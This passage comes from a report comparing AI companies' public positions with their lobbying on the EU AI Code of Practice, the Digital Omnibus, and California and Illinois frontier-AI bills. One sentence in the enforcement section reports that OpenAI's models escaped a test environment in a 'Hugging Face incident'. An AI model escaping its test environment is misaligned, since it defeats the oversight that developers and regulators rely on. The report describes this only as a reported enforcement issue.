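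About 350 other organisations, including charities, universities and smaller businesses, could attend only the general meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool, other participants voted on them, and officials normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments. Some who took part said they never received the minutes of the developers' workshops, despite a commitment to share them. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said the organisers told the groups at that workshop that only minor changes were still possible.

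Google, however, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. They did outnumber developers, but this mattered little because developers could talk to the drafters, while the others had to win a vote to ask a question. The workshops were still defensible, because the drafters needed to know what developers could do in practice. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all.

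*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that, late in the drafting, the Commission gave a few leading US companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz was a senior adviser at the Commission until 2025 and may have had good information. But the article is an opinion piece that doesn't name the companies or give a source.

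### From the second draft to the third

The second draft would have required developers to look for and reduce "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks or a loss of human oversight, and listed other risks only for consideration. In confidential papers for member states, obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the mandatory list to the optional one. The third draft made the change, so developers would have to check for discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and if it was specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

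This is better evidence of influence than OpenAI's 2022 white paper, because the request was narrow and the drafters granted it in the next draft. But they also had a legal reason for the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and discrimination is not specific to those capabilities, since much weaker systems can discriminate too. The same definition includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights, though, so the drafters could have kept discrimination on the mandatory list. The campaign groups take the identical wording as proof that Google and Microsoft coordinated, but both companies may have copied a trade association's text. In either case, the papers show what the companies asked for.

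Copyright caused the fiercest dispute. The early drafts would have required developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof by making them prove their compliance. The third draft only required developers to make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information about such datasets. A ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. It is much harder to show that a company has broken these duties than the original ones.

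There is less evidence on external evaluation. A representative of a non-profit told the campaign groups that the industry had resisted it, though far less than the copyright measures. The groups did not quote any company's request on the subject. The omission matters because Altman and Anthropic have both publicly asked for independent evaluation. If OpenAI or Anthropic argued against outside evaluators in the workshops, the minutes could show a gap between their public statements and their lobbying.

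In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that some lawmakers who had helped shape the Act were unhappy with the direction of the Code and feared that the EU would weaken its rules under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration. The campaign groups published their comparison in April, so it covers the third draft but not the final Code, which the Commission published on 10 July.

### Who signed, and what a signature shows

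The final Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories by September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Apple is not on the list.

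The Act binds all of these companies whether they signed or not. A company that stays out has to demonstrate compliance in some other way, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Signing brings several advantages:

- The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.
- Signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.
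- They belong to a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

A company that disliked the Act could therefore have good reasons to sign the Code. A signature shows that the company preferred the final Code to proving its compliance alone, but it is weak evidence of whether the company wanted binding rules. Google had cast doubt on its participation while the experts were still drafting, and it signed after they had accepted some of its requests.

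xAI's partial signature is more informative. The company wrote that it "supports AI safety", in a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Its choice fits that statement, since it accepted the chapter with the heaviest duties for advanced developers. It still has to comply with the Act's transparency and copyright rules without the Code's help.

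Meta opposed the Code, and its public and lobbying positions were almost the same. In a confidential paper, it called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in the EU, and it complained publicly that the requirements went beyond the Act. A scorecard that rewarded only consistency would therefore rate Meta highly for opposing the Code openly.

It is less clear whether Meta's refusal was ever negotiable. Nemitz and Oueslati date it to February 2025, months before the text was final. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, which sounds more like a bargaining position. Meta later signed the White House accord, which is not backed by law.

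OpenAI signed the Code and supports it in its customer guidance, which refers to a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how the company's safety practices fit the Code's requirements. The campaign groups quoted no lobbying papers from OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies were invited to the workshops, so the lack of quoted papers does not show that they asked for nothing.

Threatening not to sign was a way to lobby. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by the number of big companies that signed, which gave those companies leverage over its content. A civil society participant told the campaign groups that the drafters wanted to concede "enough to get them to sign". The Commission could have used its power to make the Code generally valid without signatures. But it was also under pressure from Washington. The US Mission to the EU wrote to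 it in April 2025 to oppose the Code, and the US administration later accused it of forcing American companies to sign.

### The calls to pause the Act

In its letter, the US Mission also pressed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. Companies and trade associations made similar requests later that year, when the Commission asked for comments on its plans to simplify digital law. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compares these submissions with the Commission's proposal.

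Meta asked the EU to pause implementation and enforcement of the whole AI Act while lawmakers reformed it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association, asked for a delay until at least 12 months after the relevant guidance, codes or technical standards were available. DigitalEurope, whose members include the largest technology companies, asked for a 12-month delay after standards were published, but only for high-risk systems.

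Only Meta's request would clearly have stopped enforcement of the general-purpose rules. CCIA's condition could have covered them too, but the Code came out in July 2025 and enforcement began in August 2026, just over 12 months later. If the Code counted as the guidance, the EU's timetable already met CCIA's condition.

The Commission published its Digital Omnibus proposal on 19 November 2025. Lobbying then moved to Parliament and the member states. The campaign groups counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right MEPs since the 2024 election, compared with one in the whole previous term. Four took place in one week of December, and the Omnibus was mentioned in most of them. The count does not show which changes Meta wanted. Part of the increase may be because far-right parties held more seats than before.

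### What the Omnibus changed

Lawmakers separated the AI amendments from the proposed changes to data protection law so that the amendments could be adopted faster. They entered into force six days before the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The table compares four requests with the proposal and the final law.

| Request | Who made it | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
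| Pause the whole Act | Meta | Delay part of it | Delay for high-risk systems, not for general-purpose models |
| Delay high-risk duties until 12 months after standards exist | DigitalEurope | Delay of up to almost a year and a half | Fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| No registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | DigitalEurope, Dot Europe | No registration | Registration with less information |
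| Wider use of sensitive data to detect bias | Google, the Information Technology Industry Council | Wider use | Wider use, where strictly necessary |

The longest delay is for high-risk systems. The rules for AI used in areas such as hiring, education and policing will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, lists several smaller changes. Providers of generative systems already on the market got four more months to mark the systems' output as artificial. Companies must now support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they understand it well enough. A narrower definition of "safety component" will keep some systems out of the high-risk category. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems for making child sexual abuse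 material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

The Omnibus did not cut or delay the AI Act's main duties on general-purpose models, the part of the Act that matters most to OpenAI and Anthropic as model developers. Those provisions, including the duties for models with systemic risk, "continue to apply as planned", according to the National Law Review.

These companies did gain from the Omnibus, because the extra time to mark AI output covers their existing products. As Google had asked, developers may also now use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in their models if this is strictly necessary.

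But the Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over AI companies. The Office already supervised many systems that a company built on its own general-purpose model. It now also supervises systems built on that model by another company in the same corporate group, with exceptions such as law enforcement, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, accept binding promises from companies and impose fines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This is hardly deregulation, though Google and Meta may welcome having one supervisor instead of many national ones.

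A provider that decides its system poses no significant risk, even though the system's use is on the high-risk list, has to register the system in a public database. Dot Europe, another trade association, argued that a provider with concrete reasons for its decision should not have to register. The Commission proposed removing the duty, and the campaign groups counted this as a victory for the industry. But lawmakers kept the duty in the final law and reduced only the amount of information required, so a study that stopped at the proposal would overstate the lobbyists' success.

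### Simpler rules or weaker ones

The companies' best argument is that the EU was not ready to apply its own law. Technical standards were late, and many member states had not set up the bodies that would check high-risk systems. Parliament and the Council accepted this in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, where they wrote that these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They said their changes would make the Act easier to apply "without reducing the level of protection". White & Case advises businesses that the extension gives them more time but does not materially reduce the work.

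Some changes fit this description well. A body that checks products can now apply once for approval under two laws, which removes duplicated paperwork and leaves the checks in place. Google's argument for using sensitive data was also reasonable, because a developer may need to know people's ethnicity to find out whether a system treats ethnic groups differently. The campaign groups reply that statistical corrections for bias often fail and that the companies end up with more personal data.

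Other requests are harder to describe as simplification. Without the register, authorities could still have asked a provider for its written assessment, but the public would not have known which providers had exempted themselves. Even if the later duties are identical, the delay also lets employers use recruitment systems for 16 months without the safeguards that the Act would have required from August 2026.

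DigitalEurope asked for a delay linked to missing standards. Meta's request is the hardest to defend on those grounds, because it asked for a pause in all enforcement, including of the general-purpose rules, for which the Commission had already published a Code. Meta wanted the EU to use the pause to carry out "meaningful reforms", which meant reopening the law. The request was at least consistent with Meta's public opposition to the Code.

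### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI by evaluating models, restricting market access and imposing fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The Office has also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

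The Commission took a sharper tone after the incidents with OpenAI's agents that summer. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), he added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, a threat it had not previously made in public over specific incidents. Regnier also called the Act "fully enforced", an exaggeration, since most of the high-risk duties did not yet apply.

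The AI Office has few people to enforce the Act. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The conservative MEP Axel Voss complained this autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The newsletter also summarises a New York Times investigation into a legal obstacle: the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. It was therefore unclear whether the Commission could act on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment.

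Microsoft lobbied for this kind of exemption in 2023, while Amodei's November 2026 proposals for US law would rule it out. If the EU decides to close this gap, Anthropic's comments on the draft will show whether the company wants the same duty in EU law.

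## Letters and testimony on state bills in California and Illinois

Researchers can usually find out what a company wanted from a US state bill without a freedom of information request. The company writes to the committee considering the bill, registers a position on it, and often sends someone to testify. Each step is tied to a numbered bill and a date, and legislatures publish the successive versions of a bill, so anyone can check which wording the company was responding to.

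Company positions changed considerably in two years. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill requiring audits, and Anthropic asked legislators to soften it. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed a milder California bill, while OpenAI asked the governor to accept commitments the company had already made elsewhere. In 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from lawsuits over disasters, then disavowed that provision and endorsed a law requiring audits.

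### How states record positions

Committee hearings give witnesses little time to explain their positions. At one California hearing, transcribed by the non-profit news organisation CalMatters, Senator Thomas Umberg gave each main witness two minutes. Other supporters and opponents could state only their name, affiliation and position, and he told anyone with more to add to send it in writing. A company's reasons are therefore more likely to be in its letter than in the transcript.

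Companies in California also label their position on a bill. Two companies may want the same changes when one chooses "support if amended" and the other "oppose unless amended", but only the second is on record against the current text. A company can use "concerns" to criticise a bill without taking a side.

Other states keep similar records. For a 2026 bill on product liability for AI systems, the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists the state's Chamber of Commerce as unfavourable and the Maryland Association for Justice as favourable with amendments, and identifies the file containing each group's written testimony. In Illinois, people and organisations file online witness slips, registering as proponents, opponents or neutral.

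### SB 1047: California, 2024

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety protocol before training and follow it
- be able to shut the model down completely
- hire an independent auditor every year
- report safety incidents to the state

California's SB 1047 would have let the state attorney general sue a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

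The table gives each company's position, with reasons drawn mainly from a summary by the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | It would hinder innovation and could drive advanced research abroad |
| Google | Oppose unless amended | Evaluations before release and state oversight would burden developers and fragment regulation |
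| Meta | Concerns | The requirements were too broad and should follow federal policy |
| Anthropic | Support if amended, then cautiously favourable | Amendments had met many of its objections |
| xAI | Elon Musk supported it in a post | Governments should regulate AI like any other risky technology |

In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, it also argued that the bill threatened the growth of AI and could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

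OpenAI was making the same case for federal oversight in public. On 29 August, the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would let it test their models before release. Altman welcomed the agreement and wrote that such testing should happen at the national level. That month, OpenAI's public statements matched its lobbying. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* objects that SB 1047 contained measures similar to those Altman had requested in Congress. The measures were similar and included audits, but Altman had made his request 15 months earlier and had asked for a federal agency.

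A weakness of the federal argument is that it applies to every state bill regardless of content, so it gives legislators nothing to amend. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision. If he was right, the letter shows that OpenAI wanted to stop the bill, but not what it thought of mandatory audits. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, summarises OpenAI as objecting to requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reports. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI lobbied Newsom to veto the bill after it passed.

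In a letter of July 2024, Anthropic asked for specific changes to California's SB 1047. As drafted, the bill would have let the attorney general penalise a developer for poor precautions before any harm had occurred. It would also have created a state body, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee the rules. Anthropic wanted to drop the division from the bill and limit early enforcement to a few situations, such as an imminent catastrophe or a company that lied about its safety plan. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so companies should write their own plans, and courts should consider the quality of a plan if a disaster followed.

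On 15 August Wiener announced amendments that granted most of these requests. They barred the attorney general from seeking civil penalties unless harm had occurred or was imminent, and they eliminated the division. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe, and they would face civil instead of criminal penalties for false statements. The annual audits stayed in the bill.

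Six days later Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". It added that it was not certain of this and still found some parts concerning or ambiguous. Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, though many people took the letter as an endorsement.

One could fairly complain that Anthropic obtained a weaker bill and then withheld the support it had offered in exchange. "Support if amended" implies support once the amendments are made, but Anthropic's letter to Newsom was much more lukewarm. However, Anthropic had not won every change it wanted, and OpenAI, Google and Meta did not give the final bill even that much approval.

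Anthropic's request to limit enforcement of SB 1047 before harm occurred seems to conflict with its June 2026 framework, which would let the government block a release before anyone was hurt. The two are almost two years apart, so this is a change of position rather than a gap between its public statements and its lobbying. Amodei's argument that early models were too weak to learn much from might explain the change, although he was discussing a pause, not SB 1047.

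### SB 53: California, 2025

The next year, Wiener introduced a less demanding bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. All developers of covered models must publish a transparency report when they release a model, report serious incidents, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The law requires no audits, and it avoids new liability and very large fines, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026).

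Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, before the legislature's final vote. It would have preferred a federal law but expected AI to keep advancing before one passed. It also argued that competition would give developers a reason to cut back their voluntary disclosures unless the law required them. Amodei had argued much the same in June, when he called for a national transparency standard, so Anthropic's position on the bill matched its public statements. The bill also required little change from Anthropic, because the company already published a safety policy.

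On 11 August, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), asked Governor Newsom to let frontier developers satisfy state requirements by signing a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or by entering into a safety agreement with a federal agency. His request, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, did not name SB 53, but the legislature was debating the bill at the time.

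OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the Code, and it had already committed to working with CAISI on tests for national security risks. Under Lehane's proposal, OpenAI would have met California's requirements without doing anything more.

Lehane argued mainly that state rules would duplicate existing ones. He added that federal testers had access to sensitive information and expertise that no state could match, and that Chinese companies would ignore state laws while their American competitors bore the cost of complying. He also warned against creating an AI version of the California Environmental Quality Act, which critics blame for slowing construction.

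The complaint about duplication was reasonable for the EU Code, whose safety chapter covers similar ground. The federal alternative is harder to defend, because letting CAISI test its models does not require a company to publish a safety framework, and requiring that was the main purpose of SB 53. California would have replaced a public duty that its attorney general could enforce with an arrangement between the company and a federal agency. The final law accepted neither alternative as a substitute for a published framework.

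OpenAI (2025) publicly posted the letter making this request the next day, so its public and lobbying positions were the same text. It also warned that some of the 1,000 AI bills then in state legislatures could become a "patchwork" that slowed innovation without improving safety.

OpenAI addressed the letter to the governor, however, and a researcher who looked only at letters to committees would miss much of OpenAI's effort to influence governors. Lehane later told Politico that governors' offices, where "the proverbial buck stops", had been especially important in California and New York. He described Newsom as sensitive to the risk that strict rules would cost the state business. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had shaped his decisions.

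Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigned for SB 53, told Politico that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken both SB 53 and SB 1047. Calvin is not neutral, since OpenAI had subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. But Lehane's letter partly supports his claim, because automatically treating companies with other commitments as compliant would have weakened the bill for the developers it covered.

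Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction, with room for improvement, only after the legislature had passed it. The comment came too late to affect votes or amendments, and Meta risked little by making it. It is much weaker evidence of support than Anthropic's endorsement, although both companies would appear as favourable in a simple count.

### SB 3444 and SB 3261: Illinois, spring 2026

The two alternatives in Lehane's letter reappeared in Illinois. On 4 February 2026 Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444. A developer with a suitable safety protocol would count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or if it had an agreement that let a federal agency test its models. This combination is unusual enough to suggest where it came from. Cunningham also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's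 *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

But the Illinois bill offered developers much more for complying than Lehane had sought in California. He had asked California to accept other safety commitments in place of its own requirements, and he had mentioned liability only as a danger to small developers and startups. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the text of SB 3444, would have protected the largest developers from lawsuits over "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

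The shield would have protected a developer only if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Victims of a qualifying developer that was merely negligent could not have recovered anything from it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis (*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, 2026) that courts do not usually consider a company's state of mind when it engages in highly dangerous activities. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked on bills to increase AI developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

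SB 3444 imposed almost no duties in exchange for the shield. A developer that published nothing would have lost its protection but broken no rule. The protocol had to explain "whether and how" outsiders would assess risks, so a company could have written that none would. The bill's main prohibition was on false statements in the certificate that a developer had to file if it relied on a federal agreement.

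Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for the bill in April. She argued against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and wanted state laws that led towards a federal one (PPC Land, 2026, citing Wired). An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while keeping AI available to people and businesses (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

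That same week, OpenAI publicly asked for more than was required by SB 3444, which had its Illinois Senate subcommittee hearing on 9 April. Three days before the hearing, OpenAI published a 13-page paper on industrial policy, which Goldman (2026) described in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists the paper's proposals, which include incident reporting and "auditing regimes for frontier AI", neither of which the bill required.

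This is closer to an inconsistency than anything in OpenAI's California record, because the statements came within days of each other and concerned the same kind of rule. But they don't directly contradict each other, because OpenAI had proposed developing audit standards and preparing for a future in which a few very capable models would need audits, and had not promised to support audits in every bill. The two Tech Policy Press articles instead compare the paper with OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 20 months earlier, and OpenAI could have changed its mind since then.

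Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that a transparency law should not be "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The bill's liability shield would have covered Anthropic too, which makes its opposition more credible than a call for rules that would mainly burden others, though Anthropic also had a reputation for safety to protect.

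Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, by Senator Mary Edly-Allen. The bill would have required large developers to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). It covered frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and chatbot providers with at least $25 million. Munis adds that developers would have been liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic sells a chatbot, so these duties would have applied to its own product.

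### The disavowal and SB 315

In mid-May, Illinois senators announced a package of eight AI bills. The main one, SB 315, was again sponsored by Edly-Allen and dealt only with frontier models. In written testimony that week, which Transformer obtained, Niedermeyer told the Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed that bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and that some people had mistaken the company's silence on the safe harbor for an endorsement.

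That explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444. The shield was the bill's central provision, and the safety protocol and the transparency report were conditions for obtaining it. Without the shield, a developer would have had no legal reason to meet those conditions. When reporters asked about the shield in April, OpenAI's spokesperson also praised the approach instead of distancing the company from it.

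Some evidence supports Niedermeyer. Lehane's 2025 letter asked for recognition of other frameworks but not for a general shield. According to PPC Land, OpenAI also told Politico in April that it would work with Illinois on a framework with "similar penalties as California and New York". OpenAI may well have cared more about aligning the rules than about liability, but it testified for a bill that would have given it both aligned rules and protection from liability.

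OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The developer must also publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and give state officials the report itself on request. The law applies from 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

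The three Illinois bills compare as follows.

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Only a condition for the shield | Required | Required from 2028 |
| Independent audit | Not required | None reported | Every year from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Not required | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Children and chatbots | Not covered | Protection plan and liability | Not covered |
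| Lawsuits over disasters | Barred unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly | No shield | No shield |
| OpenAI | Testified in support | No known position | Endorsed |
| Anthropic | Opposed | Supported | Endorsed |
| Outcome | Returned to the Assignments committee, 22 May | Set aside for SB 315 | Signed 6 July |

Transformer treats SB 315 as a continuation of SB 3261, but the negotiators removed the duties concerning chatbots and children. Edly-Allen told Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*, that she switched bills after hearing "recommendations and red lines" in talks with interested parties. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both hired lobbyists in the state capital, took part in the talks. Nobody has disclosed who set the red lines. Anthropic had less apparent reason to want the child protection duties removed, because it supported a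 stricter House bill that kept them.

Even the clearest kind of record leaves out the bargaining, and spending reports do not show it either. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (July 2026) found that OpenAI had reported over $300,000 of lobbying in California for the 2025–2026 session but none in Illinois, where it had just helped to shape two bills.

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May (CNHI, *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). SB 3444 went back to the Assignments committee the next day (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The House passed SB 315 unanimously on 27 May, over the opposition of several technology trade groups. The same day, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it had designed to fit the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

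SB 315 is the first state law to require such audits, but the audits are limited in scope. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that an auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass. Fines are also small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* infers from the two endorsements that the companies did not expect compliance to be burdensome.

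Anthropic's endorsement of SB 315 was consistent with its public position. Its June 2026 framework asked for much more, but a company can want a strong law and still accept a weaker one. Anthropic would have been inconsistent only if its lobbyists had tried to keep stronger duties out of the bill, and there is no evidence that they did.

### Why OpenAI changed its position

Press coverage best explains the disavowal. Wired reported OpenAI's support for SB 3444 on 9 April, and critics immediately attacked it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, called the bill a contender for the worst state AI bill of all time. The Secure AI Project, which campaigned against the bill, publicised a poll in which 90 percent of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Niedermeyer's testimony seems to respond to this criticism, since she complained about how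 people had interpreted OpenAI's silence.

OpenAI conceded very little by renouncing the liability shield when it did. In mid-April the bill's sponsor, Cunningham, had already told Politico that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, PPC Land reports.

The criticism does not explain OpenAI's endorsement of audits nearly as well. OpenAI could have dropped SB 3444 and asked Illinois to copy California's law, which does not require audits. Calvin, who had fought OpenAI over two California bills and had no obvious reason to flatter it, told Politico he would have expected OpenAI to do that. He found the endorsement a pleasant surprise and thought it looked like "a deliberate reset".

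OpenAI's employees may have had some influence. In Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, one employee described a tense meeting in May at which staff pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future, a super PAC. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given the super PAC $25 million. Staff had also complained in the weeks before the meeting about some of the company's policy actions, and Transformer reports that they were disappointed by its support for the liability shield.

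The timing fits, but the evidence is weak. The account of the meeting comes from one unnamed person, and Transformer does not say whether the meeting took place before OpenAI endorsed SB 315 on 13 May. The meeting seems to have been mainly about the super PAC. The result most easily traced to the staff's complaints is OpenAI's public statement of 1 June distancing itself from the super PAC.

Lehane gave Politico a more calculating account. With Congress deadlocked, he said, OpenAI was trying to persuade large states to pass matching laws that would together work as a national standard, a strategy he called "reverse federalism". He thought California, New York and Illinois had always been going to regulate and were only deciding how. Vormedal and Meckling's term for this is strategic support, in which a company backs a law it can accept because it expects some law to pass anyway. The strategy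 would also explain why OpenAI could move from SB 3444 to SB 315 within five weeks, since both bills could serve it but only SB 315 had a good chance of passing.

A more favourable explanation is that OpenAI had come to favour audits. Its April paper had proposed them before the criticism of SB 3444 began, and the company kept supporting them after Illinois had acted. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on 15 July, Lehane (2026) included independent audits among the essential elements of a state law and argued that democratic governments, "not solely" the labs, should make the critical decisions about frontier safety. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, urged other states and Congress to follow Illinois. OpenAI had by then published a blueprint for a federal law that also included audits and ruled out "blanket safe harbors", according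 to thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*.

These explanations are compatible. Public criticism and the sponsor's retreat probably explain the loss of the shield. OpenAI's support for audits looks like a deliberate choice that also suited its strategy. If the company had only wanted to end the bad press, it would have had little reason to ask for audits in federal law two months later.

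However, OpenAI does not want states to go much further than Illinois. In the July post, Lehane warned states against "policy creep" and argued that they should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that the company was enlarging its state policy team in September 2026 to pursue the same strategy.

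Campaigners are already discussing bills that would accredit auditors, set minimum safety standards and require outside evaluations of models. Under such a law, a company could no longer pass an audit by following a weak safety plan it wrote itself. OpenAI's letters on those bills will be better evidence of its view of audits than its support for SB 315, which largely let companies decide what to put in their safety frameworks.

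## Federal preemption: asking for one national rule

Congress can preempt state AI laws, which means cancelling existing ones or forbidding states to pass more. Companies that ask for preemption often ask for federal regulation in the same document. In its June 2026 blueprint, for example, OpenAI lists seven elements of a federal law for frontier developers, including audits and incident reports, and then asks Congress to preempt state laws on the same risks.

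Federal preemption is the hardest lobbying request to score. A company that defeats a state bill avoids the duties in that bill, but the effect of preemption depends on what Congress enacts instead. Companies usually ask for preemption before anyone has written the federal text, so they could end up with heavier duties than the states would have imposed, or with none.

A federal law can set a minimum that states may exceed, as Amodei proposed in November 2026, or it can set the only rule on the subject. Companies that call for a "national standard" don't always make clear which they mean. Those that complain about a "patchwork" of state laws presumably want a single rule, since a federal minimum would still let state laws differ.

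### The AI Action Plan responses of 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked the public for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March in a letter from Lehane that put preemption first among its proposals. It proposed a partnership with the federal government that companies could join "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies that joined would keep officials informed about risks and new capabilities, and in return would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the previous September.

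OpenAI opposed SB 1047 partly because, it said, the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. When the federal government asked for proposals seven months later, OpenAI did not propose any safety rule that American developers would have to follow. The change of president explains some of this, but Anthropic asked for a mandate in the same consultation.

The table compares five of the responses. The entries for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic rely on *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School study of the consultation. A dash means the study's discussion of preemption does not cite the company.

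| Company | Request on state laws | Request on federal duties |
|---|---|---|
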